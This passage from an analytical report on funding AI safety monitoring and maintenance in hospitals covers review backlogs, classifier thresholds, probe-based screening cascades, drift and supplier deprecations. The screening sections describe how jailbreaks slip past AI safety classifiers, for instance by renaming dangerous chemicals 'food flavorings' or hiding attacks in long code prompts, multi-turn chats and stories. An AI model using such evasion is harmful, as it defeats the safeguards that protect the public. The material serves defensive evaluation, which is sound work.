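The drawback is false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, 200,000 answers a day produce 1,000 flags, fewer than two of which are real failures. Ten reviewers who each handle 100 flags a day can keep up. If a budget cut leaves six, they read 600 flags a day and leave 400 unread, which adds up to 12,000 unread flags after 30 days.

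If the six reviewers read the oldest flags first, a failure that the classifier flags on day 30 waits behind 12,000 others, and nobody sees it for another 20 days. If they instead read a random 600 of each day's flags and discard the rest, effective recall falls from 0.8 to 0.48, but the expected wait rises only from 15 hours to about 25. Random sampling is much better for finding out that the system has a fault. It doesn't work where each flag represents a particular patient who needs a call back. There must be enough reviewers to read every flag in that case, or the system has to handle fewer cases.

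A backlog also remains after the cut that caused it is reversed. If the hospitals rehire four reviewers, for a total of ten, the team can only keep pace with new flags. With twelve reviewers, it would need 60 days to clear the old ones.

#### Raising the alarm threshold

Most classifiers give each answer a score and flag those above a threshold. A team with more flags than it can review will be tempted to raise the threshold until reviewers can keep up. This shortens the queue immediately but lowers recall.

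How much recall falls when the threshold is raised depends on how well the scores separate failures from harmless answers. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, and recall is 80% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Raising the threshold to cut flags to 600 a day, enough for six reviewers, lowers recall to about 75%, and cutting them to 100 a day, enough for one reviewer, lowers it to about 55%. In this example, raising the threshold slightly is better than leaving 400 flags a day unread.

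Raising the threshold loses more of the failures that the classifier's training didn't cover, because they tend to get lower scores. For example, if the classifier catches 28% of some unfamiliar kind of failure at the original threshold, it would catch about 10% at a threshold that produces 100 flags a day. Reviewers can't detect this loss from the queue, which could be empty because the system is safe or because the classifier is missing failures. A seeded test would distinguish the two cases.

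The same tradeoff appears in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which compares two Google models given the same instructions for spotting requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions and missed 16% of short attack requests. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14.1% and missed 8.6%. A manager who considered only reviewers' workload would choose Pro and miss more attack requests.

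### Cheaper screening

In early 2025, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block attempts to trick its Claude models into helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, added 23% to the computing needed to answer users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reduced this added computing.

One change was to put a small classifier, which needs about a third as much compute, in front of the full one. The small classifier read everything and passed on about 10%. Such a cascade uses c₁ + e × c₂ compute, where c₁ and c₂ are the amounts each classifier would need to run on all traffic and e is the share that the first one passes on. If the full classifier uses 1 unit, the cascade uses 1/3 + 0.1, or 0.43 units. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that because it runs on everything, so further savings had to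 come from the first stage.

The team therefore replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computing. For a mid-sized open model, the researchers estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, which reduces the relative computing to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier cascade's.

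Anthropic ran this version on live traffic in December 2025 in a trial that didn't affect users. It used 3.5% as much computing as the previous system. If that system did add 23% to computing, the new one adds about 0.8%. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with the published rate of 0.38% for the original classifiers. For the hospitals' 200,000 daily questions, that would mean 100 refusals instead of 760.

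The system that uses less computing also seems harder to break. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. One case is too few for a precise rate, but there is no sign that the reduction in computing weakened protection. The 3.5% figure excludes staff time. Testers alone spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the new version, which a hospital can't match. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

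Checking less of each exchange is a worse way to save computing. Anthropic's previous system checked questions and answers separately, so attackers told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which made the answer look innocent on its own. A classifier that read the two together used 50% more computing, and testers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt. The increase was practical because the cascade later saved more computing than this classifier added.

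#### What cheap screens miss

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on a wider range of inputs and got less reassuring results. A simple probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts full of computer code. Training on long prompts fixed most of the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The researchers instead redesigned the probe, and the version they selected missed 3% after training only on short prompts.

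That redesigned probe still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation, and 42% of attacks that another AI model had disguised as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading everything, missed 14% and 21% respectively. The probe also wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, which would mean 1,400 false flags a day for the hospitals' assistant.

When the probe decided the clear cases and passed only uncertain ones to Flash, the combination did about as well as Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. It made slightly fewer weighted errors, but the margins of error are wide. The combination can't catch an attack that the probe confidently classifies as harmless. Google has since put such probes into its public Gemini products.

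Screening with a smaller language model can save money but miss many more attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is cheaper than Flash, missed 55% of the attacks in long prompts, compared with 6% for Flash, and did worse overall than the best probes.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also finds that a probe followed by a language model typically performs as well as a language model alone, with a half to a third of the computing. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 tiny classifiers at once inside vLLM, a program for serving language models, and the model kept 97–98% of its normal speed. But the classifiers were right only about 80% of the time over 24 tasks. If one in five harmless answers set off a false alarm, a single classifier would give the hospitals 40,000 flags a day. Computing is no longer the main obstacle to reading all traffic, but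 people still have to read the flags.

| Design | Published cost | Where the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier, then full classifier (Cunningham and colleagues) | 28% of the previous system's computing | Anthropic's own system |
| Probe, then full classifier (Cunningham and colleagues) | 3.5% of the previous system's computing | Live traffic, December 2025 |
| Probe, then Gemini 2.5 Flash (Kramár and colleagues) | About 1/50 of running Flash on everything | Test sets |
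| 1,000 tiny classifiers (Spanioli and David) | 2–3% of serving speed | Serving software, with an open model |

Only whoever runs a model can install a probe, because probes read the model's internal activity. A hospital that rents a model through a supplier's interface normally can't see that activity, so it has to rely on the supplier's screening, put a separate classifier in front of the model, or run an openly available model itself. The published savings therefore go mostly to developers, and a deployer that rents a model gets them only if the supplier passes them on.

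### Choosing what people read

When reviewers can read only a fraction of the answers, giving them the ones that the model is least sure about is a poor way to catch errors that the model makes with confidence. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studied language models answering financial questions, with enough reviewers to read 20% of the answers. Methods based on the models' outputs, such as asking a model how likely its answer is to be true, caught 7% to 25% of the confident errors. A random 20% of answers would contain about 20% of them, so some of these methods were much worse than random selection. Probes that read the models' internal activity caught 26% to 40%, which still left most of the confident errors unreviewed.

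*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that reviewers should decide what to check first by weighing how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, whether they could do anything about it and how long the review would take. A wrong dose that a nurse can still correct deserves attention before a wrong opening time. When 20% of outputs were reviewed in the paper's benchmark, ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value did almost equally well on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. Review value did better on a second measure, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors a reviewer can fix. The principle is sensible, but there is little evidence that it helps in practice.

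Suppose the hospitals lose their classifier and have ten people who together read 1,000 answers a day. If they pick answers at random, the detection formula gives an expected wait of 125 days to find the first dangerous failure. Suppose also that, as in the testing example, 1% of questions (2,000 a day) are about drug doses, and that half of the dangerous failures happen there. If the reviewers read 800 dose answers and 200 others each day, the expected wait falls to about three days.

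That result depends on the guess about doses. If dose answers fail just as often as the rest, the wait is 125 days, the same as with random reviewing. The wait is longer only if dose answers fail less often than the rest, and it reaches about 620 days if they never fail.

As in testing, a random share guards against a bad guess. The 200 other reviews can find a fairly common failure that nobody expected. If one ordinary answer in 1,000 is wrong, that many random reviews a day should reveal the problem in about six days. They are nearly useless for finding a failure that happens once in 100,000 answers. They also let the hospitals estimate the failure rate for ordinary questions, which flagged answers can't provide because they aren't typical. A team that combines the two kinds of review has to weight them, counting each dose answer as 2.5 answers and each of the others as 990. Reviewers should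 draw part of the random sample from answers that the classifier passed, since those won't be checked later.

Delaying review also saves money. Checks that run overnight don't need spare computing at the busiest hour, and one reviewer can cover several systems. In the hospitals' case, a one-day delay means two more dangerous failures, far fewer than the 25 or 125 that slow detection allows. Delay also lets the classifier read whole conversations, which should help with attacks that build up over several turns. But a delayed check can't block a harmful answer. A single answer with instructions for making a weapon may do all the harm, so that check has to happen before the user sees it. Most errors in a hospital assistant are closer to the dose example, where a quick call the next morning might still help.

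### What US hospitals with more money do

The best evidence on whether better-funded organisations check their models more comes from a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, which Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed in *Health Affairs*. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises the results. Of 2,425 hospitals, 65% used predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of a fall. Of the hospitals using them, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias, meaning that a model works less well for some groups of patients.

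Hospitals checked their models more often if they had higher operating margins (the share of income left after running costs), belonged to a multi-hospital system or built their own models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that hospitals using models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to check them than hospitals using models for billing.

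A federal brief for 2024 gives much higher figures. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82% of model users evaluated accuracy, 74% evaluated bias and 79% did some evaluation or monitoring after release. Most of the difference comes from how checking is defined, rather than from a one-year increase in checking.

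The questionnaire asks what share of its models a hospital has evaluated (all, most, some, few or none). The 82%, 74% and 79% figures include hospitals that evaluated only a few. The *Health Affairs* figures almost certainly count only hospitals that evaluated all or most, because the federal brief's 2023 figures counted that way are 63% and 44%. MedTech Dive reports 1,696 model users in the study, the same as in the federal brief. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports lower figures from the 2024 answers, probably because it also counts hospitals whose models run outside the patient-record system.

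| Source and survey year | Model users counted | Models a hospital must have checked | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Health Affairs* study, 2023 | 1,696 | All or most (inferred) | 61% | 44% | not reported |
| Chang and colleagues, 2023 | 1,696 | All or most | 63% | 44% | not asked |
| Chang and colleagues, 2023 | 1,696 | At least a few | 80% | 73% | not asked |
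| Chang and colleagues, 2024 | 1,587 | All or most | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Chang and colleagues, 2024 | 1,587 | At least a few | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| Everson and colleagues, 2024 | 1,752 | All or most | 66% | 53% | 53% |

On a like-for-like basis, the share of hospitals that checked at least a few of their models barely changed between 2023 and 2024, but more hospitals now check most of their models.

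Papers have started to cite the 58% figure without its qualifier. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58.1% of hospitals evaluated and monitored models after release, without repeating that this counts only hospitals that did so for all or most of their models. A later review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, cites "only 58.1%" as evidence of systemic failure, although the hospitals' answers also support a figure of 79%.

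These percentages don't measure how good the checking was. A hospital that evaluated its models once in 2022 can give the same answer as one that checks a dashboard twice a week. One person, usually the chief information officer, answered for each hospital, and only 51% of hospitals replied in 2024. Many respondents didn't know whether their hospital evaluated its models for accuracy (15%), evaluated them for bias (21%) or monitored them (18%). Only about 3% to 5% seem to have said that they evaluated none of their models, so at most of the hospitals outside the 79%, the respondent didn't know whether anyone was monitoring the AI.

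Among hospitals that used models in 2024, 62% of those in multi-hospital systems monitored all or most models after release, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. The gap between the two groups in checking accuracy grew from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024. In an interview for Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI few testing for bias* (2025), Nong said that poorer hospitals face "two bad choices": use tools they can't validate, or go without AI and whatever benefits it brings.

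Money is only one possible reason some hospitals don't check their models. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the reasons Nong's team suggested, including cost, a lack of technical skill, underestimating the harm, and believing that nobody requires the checks. Hospitals with high margins may also differ in other ways. In the federal brief, 80% of model users with the market-leading record system had checked the accuracy of all or most models, compared with 52% of those with other systems. Good management could also produce both healthy finances and careful checking.

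Even if money does explain the gap, comparing rich and poor hospitals doesn't show what happens when a hospital's budget is cut. A hospital that loses money this year still has its dashboard and trained staff, so checking might continue for a while. It might also stop suddenly if the hospital's only analyst leaves. Many hospitals are in this position. KFF's *Hospital margins rebounded in 2023* found that 39% had negative operating margins that year, while 15% had margins of at least 15%.

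The hospitals also have more AI uses to check, and a frozen monitoring budget has to cover all of them. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Hospitals with at least one use of AI had an average of 9.4 of the 16 listed uses.

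Researchers could measure the effect of a real budget cut by following the same hospitals through a financially bad year. The questionnaire has included questions about accuracy and bias since 2023 and about monitoring since 2024, and Medicare's cost reports record operating margins. None of these studies has yet compared a hospital's checking before and after its margin fell.

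## Maintenance when staff and updates are cut

Maintenance means repairing the faults reviewers find and making routine updates to keep a system matched to the hospital that uses it. If the hospital changes and the model is not updated, the model can become less safe than it was when it passed its tests. A manager who needs to save money may overlook this risk because the model itself has not changed.

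### How an unchanged model becomes unsafe

Drift can begin with a change in the inputs, the users, a component, or the relation between inputs and outcomes. Mayo's radiology department has experienced most of these. Its new photon-counting CT scanners often produce larger images with thinner slices than the older machines. The program that outlines the arteries of the head and neck was trained only on images from the older machines, and Cook and colleagues show that its monthly crash rate rose through much of 2024.

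A different problem arose when someone new to the department's image viewer wanted kidney stone measurements. Misled by the way the viewer lists results, this user also responded to body-composition results that nobody needed. Such responses can add information to a patient's record. The team noticed the problem because the weekly count of responses was far above normal, and it rewrote its training material. In another case, a change to the clinic's technical set-up stopped images from reaching a program that outlines the prostate for radiotherapy. The team retired the program because another one already did the same job.

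The relation between inputs and outcomes is harder to observe, and Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) explain in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that a useful model can change it. Suppose a model warns that certain patients are likely to deteriorate, and nurses treat them early. Fewer of them deteriorate, so the warnings look exaggerated. If engineers retrain the model on the new records without accounting for the early treatment, it will learn that the warning signs are fairly harmless and may then miss the patients who most need the treatment.

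Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four got worse over that period, during which nobody changed the models, their thresholds or their intended use.

| System | Ranking score before release | Ranking score from month 6 | Calibration slope before release | Calibration slope from month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
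| A: deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| D: bad outcomes within 30 days, from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The ranking score (AUROC) is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a patient who has the outcome than for one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The calibration slope compares the spread of the model's predicted risks with the spread of the real ones. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme.

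The usual formula for correcting a model's risks shows what this means for a patient. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the risk:

log-odds of the real risk = intercept + slope × log-odds of the stated risk

After month 6, System A's calibration intercept was −0.36 and its slope was 0.71. If Kopanitsa fitted the two together, patients with a predicted risk of 5% had a real risk of about 8%, and those with a predicted risk of 80% had a real risk of about 65%. A ward that calls a doctor when the predicted risk reaches 8% would therefore leave some patients waiting who should have been seen.

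In the first six months, System A's ranking score fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, but its slope had already fallen to 0.88. A hospital that tracked only the ranking score would have noticed the decline late. The slope fell furthest in periods when more of the model's inputs were missing or late, such as recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished forms. Changes in patient demographics had little to do with it. The link with missing data is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that missing data caused the decline. The study also excluded retrained systems, so it can't show how much upkeep would have helped.

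*High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI that reads tissue samples, calls decline in performance a risk rather than inevitable. It cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found decline in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but cautions against taking this as the share of pathology tools that will degrade.

### What a repair involves

The artery program at Mayo shows most of the steps. Imaging specialists raised the alerts by filing a ticket when the program crashed. Diagnosis was slow because each case looked unique on its own. At the 2024 annual review, the team compared all the failed scans with the successful ones. Most failures came from the new scanners, but the scanners weren't at fault. The program was failing on very large images and very thin slices.

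While developing a new model, the team stopped sending the program images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm. The program had often run for more than an hour on such images before failing, longer than a specialist typically needs to do the outlining by hand. The change cost little, but specialists had to outline these images themselves until the new model was ready.

After a fix like this, a regression test has to confirm that ordinary scans still reach the program and produce correct results. Someone then has to release the change. *High Time for Pathology AI* calls for version control, a named person to approve each update, an audit trail and a plan for going back to the old version. For the last step, documentation, Faust and colleagues recommend a written procedure that names a contact for each kind of problem and explains how clinicians should work while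 a model is down.

The table lists the skill each step needs. The last column is inferred, because nobody seems to have measured these effects separately.

| Step | Skill needed | What happens if the only person who has it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Knowing what a correct output looks like | Users get used to the errors and stop reporting them |
| Diagnosis | Analysing data, and knowing how the hospital produces them | Staff treat each case as a one-off, or retrain a model that was never at fault |
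| Fix | Knowing the code, and having the access rights to change it | Clinicians work around the fault by hand |
| Regression test | Judging outputs and keeping the test cases up to date | The team skips the test, or runs old cases that no longer resemble real use |
| Release | Authority to approve a change and to reverse it | A finished fix waits for a signature, or goes out without one |
| Records | Having done the repair | The next person starts the diagnosis from scratch |

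Losing the person who diagnoses faults is probably the most expensive cut, because the diagnosis determines what the repair costs. *From prototype to deployment*, a framework for law-enforcement AI in the EU, requires a root-cause assessment before any correction, so that a model is retrained only when the fault is in the model itself. Without that assessment, an organisation may pay to retrain a model when it only needed to correct a scan description.

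### UW Health's missing list of diagnoses

UW Health's fall in coding accuracy, from 79% to 35%, began with a change to its note template. In the summer of 2024, the health system gave 20 clinicians an AI note-drafting tool made by Abridge. The standard template had automatically listed every diagnosis the clinician entered during the visit, including those attached to an order or prescription, and the list reminded clinicians to document support for each one. Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2025) report in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* that staff left the list out of the new template to simplify it and to rely on the AI's own assessment section.

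Notes and diagnosis codes then stopped matching, though the AI model itself was not at fault. Some diagnoses in the notes were missing from the visit's list. Others were listed without support in the note, which can lead an insurer to refuse the claim. Some codes were vaguer than before, which can make patients look less ill in their records than they are.

Wang and Wang credit the hospital's monitoring process with finding the problem, specifically a manual review of 797 visits. The weekly reviews dealt mainly with clinicians who seldom used the tool. An automatic drift check compared three measures over four-week windows and required action only when a change was statistically significant. Around the time of the template change, the average time spent on notes rose by 0.43 hours per eight-hour day, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.91. Use of the tool fell by about 7 percentage points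 and after-hours work rose by a third of an hour, both with even wider margins. None of these changes would have triggered the automatic check, so a hospital that kept it and cut the manual review would probably have missed the fault.

The repair was simple once people understood the cause. Staff restored the list as a block of text that updates automatically, gave clinicians targeted training and changed the instructions for new users. Accuracy returned to 80%. A dashboard showing 35% accuracy would not have fixed the problem without someone who could edit the template and someone who knew why the list had been there.

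UW Health had more help than most hospitals would. It was preparing a clinical trial of the tool, a federal research grant helped fund *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, and some of the paper's authors worked for Abridge. The hospital took over the dashboard when the preparatory phase ended, so the dashboard's upkeep now depends on the hospital's priorities.

### When the people who know the system leave

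Owens and colleagues call unclaimed maintenance work a "responsibility vacuum". Staff turnover makes it harder to fill. One of their 21 interviewees, who worked in clinical informatics (hospital data and software), called keeping people the hardest part of the job. A university team can afford only junior engineers, who leave for better-paid work once they are trained. A team can therefore lose expertise under a pay freeze, even without layoffs.

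Several interviewees doubted that the IT department could take on the work without an overhaul, though moving it there is an obvious way to save money. The chief medical informatics officer of a major academic hospital recalled that about five years earlier nobody there monitored anything, and that they started with one check a year because it was better than nothing. The researchers found no well-resourced maintenance plan at any institution, including large academic ones that build their own AI. Their sample had no separate group of hospital IT staff, who might have described their capacity differently.

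Some of the knowledge a hospital loses when it cuts staff is spread across several people. An informatician gave the hypothetical example of several nurses who, months apart, each see a tool fail for the same uncommon kind of patient and assume it was a one-off. Someone has to stay long enough to connect the cases.

Mayo's radiology team monitors 17 algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Software emails IT staff daily about crashes or high memory use. Every week the team checks for changes in use, failures and inputs, with automatic alerts for changes such as a new scanner model. A steering committee requires a full review of each algorithm every year, including its users' views. The team was formed in 2019 but began monitoring in earnest only in 2024. Before that, radiologists often had to flag missing results themselves, which delayed their reports.

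Cook and colleagues don't give the hours or the cost, though the paper's 24 authors come from radiology, IT and the clinic's digital health centre. The annual review explained the artery program's crashes, but it would be tempting to cancel under budget pressure because the daily alerts would continue without it.

Hanna and colleagues (2026) drew lessons from monitoring four predictive models in different clinical settings. Wang and Wang cite that work and Mayo's to support scheduled checks, clear routes for escalating problems, and pairing a technical owner with an operational one. Pairing also gives some protection against resignations, because a second person knows the system. One of Owens's interviewees pointed to American hospital laboratories, which must by law appoint a director who answers for the quality of the tests, though that requirement doesn't fund the work.

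### How postponed repairs pile up

In a hypothetical case where 10 faults arrive each month and the remaining staff can fix 8, there are 24 open faults after a year. This calculation leaves out the time staff spend working around open faults and separating their effects from those of newer ones.

If each open fault takes up a twentieth of one repair's time every month, the backlog grows each month by 2 faults plus 5% of its current size. After t months it is 40 × (1.05ᵗ − 1), which is 32 faults after one year and 89 after two. In month 33 it reaches 160, and the staff spend all their time coping with open faults and fix none.

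Reversing the cut doesn't solve the problem either. With 32 faults open, a team restored to its old capacity of 10 repairs a month loses 1.6 of them to the backlog. It fixes 8.4 faults while 10 new ones arrive, so the backlog keeps growing. The hospital would need a team able to make at least 11.6 repairs a month to stop that growth. The 5% is a guess, and with a smaller figure the backlog would grow more slowly, but restoring the old budget is not enough if open faults take up any repair capacity at all.

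Unfixed faults also make testing harder. If they have raised a system's failure rate from 2% to 4%, detecting a further rise of two percentage points takes about 1,860 runs of each version instead of 1,140, and testers have to decide whether each failure comes from an old fault or a new one. One fault can hide another. For example, while images fail to reach a program, testers can't tell whether it would still outline them correctly.

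However, counting tickets can exaggerate the problem. Many of the crashes at Mayo had one cause, which the team could see only after enough cases had accumulated. Some waiting is useful, provided that somebody eventually examines the accumulated cases. Which faults staff leave open also matters. If they repair the most dangerous ones first, the 24 left after a year are the mildest, but a team that has to report how many tickets it closed will be tempted to fix the easy ones instead.

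### What can wait

New features can usually wait. Users of Mayo's AutoFuse, which aligns PET scans with CT or MR images, asked for support for more radioactive PET tracers. Delaying that for a year would inconvenience them but make no patient less safe. Work on low-risk tools can often wait too. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) advises much more rigorous monitoring for a model that influences the treatment of acutely ill patients than for a tool that schedules appointments. The same ranking makes sense for repairs.

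Retraining can often wait longer than people expect. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats it as an option after a root-cause investigation, not an automatic response to every shift in the data. If a model's stated risks have drifted but it still ranks patients as well as before, as in System C, correcting the risks with the formula above takes only two new numbers, though someone still has to collect recent outcomes to estimate them. The correction can't repair a model's ranking, so it would help less with System D.

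Staff should fix faults that produce wrong but plausible answers without delay, and do the same for missing inputs to a system that affects urgent care. If the only person who understands a system is leaving, writing down what they know should come before any repair, because nobody can do it afterwards.

### Where AI makes maintenance cheaper

UW Health also provides the best evidence that AI can reduce the labor of maintenance. Its professional coders spent 598 hours checking diagnosis codes by hand, or about 45 minutes per visit if all of that time went to the 797 visits. The hospital could not keep this up for a larger group of clinicians, so it built an automatic coder on OpenAI's GPT-4o and ran it on 30,468 visits over three months. At the human rate, those visits would have taken about 22,900 hours, roughly a year of full-time work for eleven people.

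For the ten most common diagnoses, the automatic coder found about two thirds of the codes that the professionals had assigned, and 88% of its codes matched theirs. Its overall scores for how well notes supported their codes had a 0.97 correlation with the professionals' scores. It is therefore better at showing that accuracy has dropped than at judging a single visit, and it would probably have detected a fall from 79% to 35%.

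Other evidence also suggests that AI does not always create more work than it removes. Wang and Wang describe a 12-month controlled study of AI-assisted documentation in German eye care. Senior doctors kept reviewing the documents, and their revisions did not increase significantly compared with the control group. Using AI to fix software may be cheaper still. Asgari and colleagues report a median cost of 45 cents for an agent's attempt at a real software fault, which is trivial next to the cost of an engineer's time, even if many attempts fail.

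Diagnosis is further behind. Naveed and colleagues found no source in which a whole system was monitored in live use, from the incoming data to the decisions people make with the output. Without such monitoring, it is hard to trace a symptom to its cause. AI agents may well take over more of this work, but the published results are not yet strong enough for a hospital to rely on when deciding which analyst to keep this year.

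The automatic coder is also one more system to maintain. If the supplier changes the underlying model, somebody has to compare the tool's codes with a professional coder's again. Coding 100 visits by hand every quarter would take about 300 hours a year at UW Health's apparent rate, half the time the original check took. A hospital that dismissed all its coders to pay for the tool would have nobody to do this work.

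## Suppliers, contracts and outside evaluators

UW Health built its automatic coder on GPT-4o, which OpenAI will shut down on 14 January 2027. If the hospital still runs the coder on OpenAI's own service, it has to pick another model by then and compare the new codes with a professional coder's. The supplier's decision creates this work, and most deployers depend on several suppliers.

### Who supplies what

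A hospital's AI assistant depends on a model provider, which trains the language model, and a cloud host, which runs it and stores the logs. An application vendor turns the model into a tool nurses can use. A monitoring vendor sells the classifiers and dashboards used to check the assistant's answers, and a data supplier provides reference material such as drug lists and laboratory codes. An outside evaluator, which did not build the system, tests it.

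| Supplier | What it provides for safety | What a cheaper contract tends to drop |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Screening for misuse, notice before a model changes or disappears | A fixed version of the model, long notice |
| Cloud host | Logs, access control, help during outages | Long storage of logs, fast support |
| Application vendor | Repairs, news of changes to the product, sometimes human moderators | Notice of changes, the right to run tests, short response times |
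| Monitoring vendor | Alerts, stored results of past tests | Coverage, export of records |
| Data supplier | Corrections, warning of new codes and formats | Frequent updates, warning of changes |
| Outside evaluator | Failures that the builders did not look for | Repeat tests, expert probing |

Nobody seems to have compared cheap AI contracts with expensive ones, so the last column is inferred from suppliers' published terms and what each item costs them to provide.

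Cutting back one contract can make another useless. Suppose a hospital saves $18,000 on a $180,000 licence by giving up log export and accepting a reply on the next working day instead of within four hours. Its monitoring software, which it still pays for, now has no logs to read. If a nurse reports the wrong-dose fault on a Friday evening, the vendor doesn't start work until Monday morning. At two dangerous answers a day, about five more patients get one over the weekend.

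Suppliers can also come under financial pressure, and their customers may not notice. Character.ai, which let people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. BetaKit's *Is Character.ai the first AI domino?* puts its operating expenses at $18.5 million a month in 2025, mostly for computing, against revenue of $2.8 million that December. Finance.ua's *Перший гучний крах ШІ-стартапу. Чому Character. ai продають*, a Ukrainian summary of the court papers, reports that the company moved to cheaper open models and cut staff before it failed. These changes helped to nearly halve a computing bill that had reached $13.8 million a month in late 2024. Users would have seen only that the product still worked. The company was also facing lawsuits over child safety, and it is unknown how many of the departing staff worked on safety.

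### When a provider retires a model

Model providers withdraw old models mainly because serving them takes up computing capacity. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its main models, three for specialised variants and perhaps two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns call for faster withdrawal. It gave users of GPT-5 mini exactly six months. Users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got three, and OpenAI didn't explain why in its notice. A customer on OpenAI's forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice". A notice period written into a contract protects customers better than one in a published policy.

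Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice before a model's retirement. The company announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on 30 November. The page also lists an earliest retirement date for each current model, such as 22 September 2027 for Claude Opus 5.5, so a customer can include the next forced retest in next year's budget.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, requests to a retired model fail. Google has started sending such requests to a different model. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and on 8 October began answering requests for it with Gemini 3.8 Flash, without earlier warning in its changelog. On 18 September it wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models "are not deprecated". On 2 November it deprecated two of them, and from 1 December requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro went to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from a lighter product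 line, according to TecAdmin's *Gemini 2.5 Pro & Flash Shutdown on 1 Dec 2026* (2026).

Companies that host other firms' models set their own retirement dates, sometimes with much less notice. The table draws on Databricks' *Retired models policy*, Cloudflare's *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* (2026) and DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy*. Ordinary cloud services give longer notice. AWS's *Services in Sunset* gives a typical period of 12 months.

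| Company | Notice before a model goes | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months, 3 months or about 2 weeks, by type of model | They fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | They fail |
| Databricks | 30 or 90 days | Customers have to move beforehand |
| Google | 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro, none in the changelog for Gemini 3.7 Flash | Another Google model answers |
| Cloudflare | About three weeks for models withdrawn in May 2026 | For one model, a more expensive successor answers |
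| DigitalOcean | 14 days | They fail |

Fourteen days' notice is too short for one reviewer to do a proper retest. Checking whether a new model has raised the failure rate from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 runs, if the old model's results are on file. A reviewer who grades 100 outputs a day needs more than 11 working days, and the notice period has only ten. Grading costs $11,400 at $10 a review, and computing adds about $2,100. The total is more than a quarter of the $50,000 that the hypothetical hospital spent on reviews before its cut. If the cut leaves $10,000 for reviews, the hospital can't afford one such retest.

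Rerouting requests to a different model is probably worse for safety than returning an error, though it may be easier on the customer. Somebody files a ticket within the hour when requests fail, whereas a rerouted service keeps running even though the old test results no longer describe it. Rerouting can also change the models used for monitoring. The low-cost screening method that Kramár and colleagues tested passed its uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Since 1 December, anyone who built that design on Google's public interface has been getting answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The newer model may well be the better screen, but in the previous generation the Lite version missed far more attacks hidden in long prompts, so a team would need to test the new model.

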